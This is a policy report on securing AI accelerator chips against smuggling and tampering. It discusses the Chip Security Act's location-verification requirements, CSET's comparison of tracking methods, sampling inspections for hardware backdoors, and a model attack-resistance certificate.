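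Aarne and Petrie suggest another way to build a device that rivals could both trust. Each device would contain two guarantee processors with the same specification, one made by each bloc, and would lock if their outputs differed. A backdoor in one processor would be useless unless the other processor had the same one. The circuit that compares the outputs would still need an enclosure that both blocs trust, such as one bloc's enclosure inside the other's. Aarne and Petrie estimate that this design would raise the extra cost from 5 percent of the chip's price to perhaps 10 percent.

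Guards and cameras are meant to stop anyone from tampering with the chip unobserved, so this approach requires the least protection in the chip itself. It is also the most intrusive for the owner, who has to let a rival's guards or a neutral body into the building permanently. Aarne and Petrie propose cameras from a trusted party as a cheaper supplement to visits, provided the pictures reveal nothing about what the servers are computing.

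A video tour filmed by the owner is cheaper still, but Avellar and Grunewald warn that the owner could stage it or generate it with AI. They would combine methods, using signal delays to check locations routinely and sending an inspector only when something looks wrong. This suits the US agency that enforces export controls, whose budget they describe as relatively small. Combining methods also reduces the damage if one fails. If a cheat has a 22 percent chance of escaping the chip inspections and an independent 50 percent chance of escaping all the outside checks, the chance of escaping both is 11 percent. This calculation holds only if no single trick defeats both, and an owner who moves the work to unregistered chips in a secret building escapes the inspectors, the taps and the guards at once.

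## Writing physical security into laws and agreements

A law requiring AI chips to be secure could not be enforced, because no laboratory can confirm that a chip is secure. Legislators can instead require a feature (such as a sensor that erases keys), a certificate under an existing scheme, or an attempt by independent specialists to break the chip within stated limits. The Chip Security Act, a US bill against the smuggling of AI chips, would require a feature and leave the Commerce Department to decide how well it must withstand attack.

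### What the Chip Security Act would require

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the bill in May 2025. A copy from the House Select Committee on China defined a "chip security mechanism" in a single phrase, which covered any security mechanism in software, firmware or hardware and any physical one. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a later version by 42 votes to 0, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*. In June 2026 one of its House sponsors, Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, proposed adding a longer text to the annual defence bill. It would make the Secretary of Commerce require a mechanism for every advanced data-centre AI chip that goes abroad, and these would count:

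- periodic audits or inventories at the place where the chip is supposed to be
- periodic statements by a US company, or another that the Secretary considers reliable, that all its chips are accounted for (the bill calls these attestations, though no device signs them)
- location checks based on signal delay, using secure software or firmware
- anything else that the Secretary decides can show "with significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip

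Only the location check, among the mechanisms named, relies on a secret inside the chip. If the Secretary accepted audits, a chip with no tamper protection could comply. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that "periodic" audits need not be random, so an owner might know when to hide things. She says she has no legal experience, but the objection is sound, and the dummy servers in the Super Micro case suggest that smugglers prepare for inspections.

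The duty itself has changed from version to version.

| Version | What the mechanism must do | Deadline after enactment |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Verify location | 180 days |
| August 2025 | "Permit" location verification | 1 year |
| March 2026 | Enable "reliable verification" of illegal diversion, "to the maximum extent practicable" | 1 year |
| June 2026 | Enable "reliable verification", as far as this is consistent with the Secretary's own recommendations | 1 year |

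The August wording comes from an amendment published by the House Rules Committee (2025). The phrase "to the maximum extent practicable" would have let a manufacturer argue that strong protection was impracticable, but it would also have given the Secretary a reason to ask for as much as possible. Huizenga's text drops the phrase and instead has the Secretary recommend mechanisms to Congress within 210 days. If those recommendations were weak, the duty would be weak too.

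None of this specifies what kind of attacker the hardware must resist. The June text does not define "reliable", "secure" or "significant confidence", set a level of attack resistance, or require an independent evaluation. It also limits the Secretary to techniques that are feasible on the day the bill becomes law, which probably excludes the enclosures that start-ups are still developing.

The text is better on what should happen later. Within two years, the Secretary would have to assess possible improvements, including how susceptible they are to tampering and what it would cost to circumvent them "at-scale". This is close to the cost model of a fixed sum for developing an attack plus a sum for each chip, and a regulator needs both figures. But the text doesn't specify who should produce the estimate or whether anyone has to attempt an attack. The Secretary could then take two more years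 to require an improvement, but wouldn't have to require one. If the bill became law at the end of December 2026, basic mechanisms would be due at the end of 2027, and better tamper protection might follow at the end of 2030. Congress could get the cost estimate much sooner by requiring it in the 210-day report.

A licence accelerator is outside the bill's scope. Huizenga's text says that nothing in it directs the Secretary to require a kill switch, geofencing or any other mechanism that may hinder the chip's functions, or a location check that needs hardware changes. The bill also doesn't apply to chips in the United States, so chips bought there and smuggled out might not have any mechanism.

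The duty to report tampering has also changed since March. The committee's version, as Rehman quotes it, called for a rule that "includes" a duty to report chips whose location the mechanism cannot confirm, including those with signs of tampering. The June version says that the rule "may include" this duty. Without it, a manufacturer could learn that somebody had broken its mechanism and not report it.

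By early December 2026 the bill had not become law but was likely to. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that the Senate's defence bill contained it and that the Trump administration had commented on the details of the chip bills without endorsing them. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* then reported that the leaders of both chambers and the last committee chairman whose consent was needed had agreed to put it into the final package with minimal changes. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. The negotiators had not yet published the final wording, so anyone relying on the June text will need to check it against the final version.

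### The dispute over tracking

The sponsors want to catch smugglers, and they have a good case that existing enforcement is failing. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) mentions an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. The original bill also offered exporters a bargain. If detection improved, the government could loosen export controls and approve larger shipments to partner countries. That bargain makes the strength of the mechanism more important, because if the government approved larger shipments based on a check that smugglers could easily cheat, more chips might reach China than before.

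The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said that Nvidia's representatives had told him otherwise in private. He said their reaction in technical discussions was "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) repeats his account from MIT Technology Review. The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to MIT Technology Review's request for comment.

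Nvidia's actions since then support Foster on feasibility. In the week of the agreement in Congress, it announced that specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors' locations for government audits. The industry association still has a point about testing, because a demonstration with uncompromised chips shows that a location check works, but not that it works against someone who has copied a chip's key. Foster's remark and the association's letter both address whether companies can install the mechanisms, and neither gives the cost of defeating them.

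Foreign buyers worry instead about hidden functions in the chips. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that Chinese authorities questioned the security of Nvidia's chips in 2025, and that Nvidia then said they contained no kill switches or backdoors. Location checks require neither, but a buyer who can't inspect the firmware has to take the manufacturer's word for that. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) cites a Reuters report that US authorities had secretly put tracking devices in some chip shipments, which probably added to buyers' distrust. Critics fear that customers will turn to Huawei, although its chips were well behind Nvidia's.

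The CAIS Action Fund, which supports the bill, replies that the location data would stay with companies unless they found credible evidence of diversion or tampering. The Fund was defending the 2025 version. Huizenga's text would let the Secretary keep a record of the location and user of every exported chip, so the reply should be less reassuring to a foreign government that objects to such a record. The Fund also rejects a comparison with the Clipper chip, because a location check gives nobody access to the owner's data. That is true of the check itself, but an evaluator would need to establish whether the firmware that performs it contains anything else, and the bill does not provide for an evaluator.

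Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* objects that a chip's location means little without context, since a GPU in Singapore might serve a US company or an intermediary working for China. Location checks do miss this difference, but they are still useful because a chip that has left Singapore without permission is worth investigating whoever it serves. Another bill in the same package, the AI Overwatch Act, deals with Chinese companies' remote use of chips abroad.

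### CSET's comparison of methods

*Tracking AI Chips* is the most systematic study of the bill's options. Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, published it in October 2026. They compared physical inspections, inspections by post, video inspections, inventory software and several ways of locating a chip electronically, and assessed whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Feldgoise explained the findings in an interview with Tavenner.

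Only physical inspections and location checks based on signal delay met all four criteria. Every other method fell short on security. CSET recommends that the Commerce Department initially accept any method that meets the criteria. This would rule out relying on inventory software alone, and possibly Fleet Intelligence, though the interview doesn't mention that product. It would also be stricter than the June text, which lets the Secretary choose any of these methods.

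The team also simulated more than ten million scenarios to compare costs. Physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than signal-delay checks in any scenario. But Feldgoise says that signal-delay checks have serious limitations, and would keep inspections as a supplement, especially for following up on suspicious results.

CSET's ranking could change if copying a chip's identity key became cheap. Suppose, using invented prices, that a delay check costs $1 per chip and an inspection $100, and that the check catches every diverted chip whose key hasn't been copied. If smugglers copied the keys of 99.5 percent of diverted chips, the check would catch only one in 200, and inspections that always detected a missing chip would find twice as many per dollar. Smugglers are probably far from copying that many keys, so the delay check still looks likely to catch more diverted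 chips per dollar. But smugglers who copy keys would do so for their largest shipments, which only an inspection would find.

Avellar and Grunewald say a government could introduce their own set of methods within about a year, which matches the bill's deadline. Neither study sets a pass/fail test for whether a chip is "secure". The Commerce Department could set one in its final rule by stating how much a smuggler would have to spend to copy a key.

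### When each side distrusts the other's chips

To guard against possible backdoors in Chinese chips, a 2022 US law bars federal agencies from buying electronics that contain chips from three named Chinese manufacturers. National Law Review's *Decoupling from Chinese Chips* quotes the stated concern about "hardware backdoors, malicious firmware, and malicious software". A rule proposed in February 2026 would require sellers to certify that they have made a reasonable inquiry into where their chips come from. According to Mondaq's *Federal Agency Restrictions On Purchasing Products Or Services With Certain Chinese Semiconductors*, this means questioning suppliers and collecting documents, so sellers could make the inquiry without opening a chip.

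Two rivals can't use this method if a treaty requires the same device in both countries. Each must believe that the device will withstand attacks by the other's laboratories, and also that the device in its own data centres won't spy on it or sabotage its accelerators. Evidence for one of these beliefs may be useless for the other, and a device that nobody can open is also hard to inspect for hidden surveillance equipment.

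Joint design lets engineers from both sides see every decision and object to it. They can still miss a weakness, since Dual EC got into a public US standard with its backdoor. A simple specification helps more than a large committee, because each side's experts can check all of it. States that would rather not depend on their experts finding every weakness could instead use Aarne and Petrie's pair of processors, one from each bloc.

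A jointly designed device also has to be open to both states, which can lower its rating under ENISA's method for smartcards. A treaty should therefore require a score that assumes the attacker has the full design. No chipmaker would publish the design of a leading accelerator for this purpose, so the open part would have to be a small, separate security chip.

Even a good joint design can't ensure that a state will report a weakness its laboratory finds. Reporting it would lead to a repair that stops both sides from exploiting it. Keeping quiet would preserve a way to cheat, at the risk that the other side had found it too. A rival's statement that it found nothing is therefore very weak evidence, and each state should rely mainly on its own specialists' attempts to break into the device.

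### Checking that a chip matches its design

A factory can add circuitry that was not in the approved design, such as a backdoor that opens only when it receives a certain 128-bit number. Ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal such a backdoor, so inspectors have to examine the circuit. Trying all of the roughly 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible numbers at a billion per second would take about 10²² years.

They can remove the chip's layers one at a time and photograph each with an electron microscope. The work depends on the chip's area. If each pixel covers 5 by 5 nanometres, the number of pixels in one layer is

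area / (5 × 10⁻⁹ m)².

For illustration, take a microscope that records ten million pixels a second.

| Area to examine | Pixels per layer | Time per layer |
|---|---|---|
| A large accelerator, 8 square centimetres | 32 trillion | 37 days |
| A security chip, 1 square millimetre | 40 billion | about 67 minutes |

An advanced chip has more than ten layers of wiring, so one microscope would need over a year to photograph a single accelerator, but could photograph the security chip in a day or two. Making the security chip by an older process, with larger features, would allow larger pixels and shorten the work further. Some alterations change a transistor's electrical properties but not its shape. Photographs would miss these, so inspectors need electrical measurements as well. Each side also has to trust its own microscope and the software that compares the pictures with the design.

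The examination destroys the chip, so inspectors can test only a sample, and the results are evidence about the other chips only if nobody knew in advance which ones would be taken. Suppose two states need 10,000 devices. If 1 percent are altered, a laboratory needs about 300 samples to have a 95 percent chance of including an altered one. A state can't count the samples its rival examined, because the rival may have altered the devices. Each state therefore needs 300 samples of its own, and together they have to order 10,600 devices. The extra 600 cost $18 million if they are whole accelerators at $30,000 each, or $60,000 if they are separate security chips at, say, $100 each.

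The states can choose the samples with a method related to masking a secret bit. Each state picks a long random number and publishes a digital fingerprint of it, which commits the state to the number without revealing it. Both then reveal their numbers, check them against the fingerprints and combine them with XOR to get the list of samples. The list is random if at least one of the numbers was. A state that dislikes the emerging list might refuse to reveal its number, so the treaty should treat a refusal as a failed inspection. Guards from both sides then have to watch the remaining devices until installation, because swapping devices after the draw would make the procedure pointless.

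An honest circuit can still leak information through its messages. Many signature methods use a fresh random number each time, and a device could be made to choose numbers that encode part of a model's weights. Designers can avoid this by picking a method that allows only one valid signature for each message. The host could also pass all messages through its own computer and release them on a fixed schedule, so that their timing reveals nothing. But a location check based on signal delay would then no longer work, so the two states would have to decide whether they needed that check more than protection against timing leaks.

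### A model certificate

A certificate for governance hardware could state the result of an attack in a form a regulator can use. The example below is for the licence accelerator, with smugglers as the attackers. All the figures are invented.

| Item | Content of the certificate |
|---|---|
| Product | Circuit revision 3 with firmware version 12, in the only mode it offers |
| Claim | Attackers within the limits below cannot unlock eight or more of ten new accelerators in five working days, and cannot find any method that works without opening the server. Extraction of the identity key is not covered |
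| Attacker | Owns the chips, has the full design and need not hide. Five specialists with $3 million of instruments have six months to develop a method, and two technicians then apply it |
| Sample | The regulator picked sixty accelerators at random from finished stock |
| Test effort and result | The team worked 30 person-months. Its technicians unlocked three of the ten and ruined four. A confidential annex lists every method tried |
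| Expiry | Two years after the test |
| Duty to retest | Within 90 days of a change to the licence check, a published attack on a similar chip or a large fall in the price of the equipment needed |
| Consequences of a break | The manufacturer informs the regulator within three days and stops shipping the model. Inspections begin at every site with more than 500 of the chips |

The result is more useful than a pass alone because the regulator can use it to estimate how long an attack would take and how much it would cost. If each pair of technicians unlocked three chips a week, five pairs would need about two years and eight months to unlock 2,048 accelerators. They would ruin about 2,700 others, worth about $82 million, or $40,000 for each chip unlocked. A smuggler would give up if an unlocked chip sold for only $30,000, but might not if it sold for $60,000. The regulator could repeat the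 calculation whenever prices changed, without asking for a new test.

The regulator should choose the laboratory, even if the manufacturer pays. Sixty accelerators would cost $1.8 million, and five specialists working for six months at an assumed $25,000 a month each would cost $750,000. Even if the laboratory had to buy all $3 million of instruments for this one test, the total would be about $5.6 million, less than 0.2 percent of the price of 100,000 accelerators. A manufacturer could reasonably object to the six-month delay, but not to the cost.

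Withdrawing a certificate does not affect accelerators that owners already have, which is why the example specifies inspections. Shorter licences would not help once somebody could run the chips without a licence. The manufacturer also needs a financial reason to care whether its licence check holds. It could put down a deposit of 1 percent of the price, which it would lose if someone refuted the claim before the claim expired. For 100,000 chips, the deposit would be $30 million. The deposit would also give the manufacturer a reason to conceal a break, so the regulator should pay part of it to whoever reports one.

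A FIPS 140-3 certificate confirms that a module has the required features, and a European Common Criteria certificate also states its level of attack resistance. From the proposed certificate, the regulator would also learn how fast attackers could repeat a break and what happens after one.

The Commerce Department could probably require something similar under the June text of the Chip Security Act by accepting only certified location checks as "reliable". The certified claim would then be about copying identity keys. A six-month test that started promptly would finish within the one-year deadline.

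A treaty would need two certificates for each device, one from each side's laboratory, and an agreed procedure for when either lapses. Without one, a state could get rid of an inconvenient device by refusing to renew its certificate. The parties could agree in advance that guards and cameras from both sides would take over within a month, which would make refusing much less attractive.
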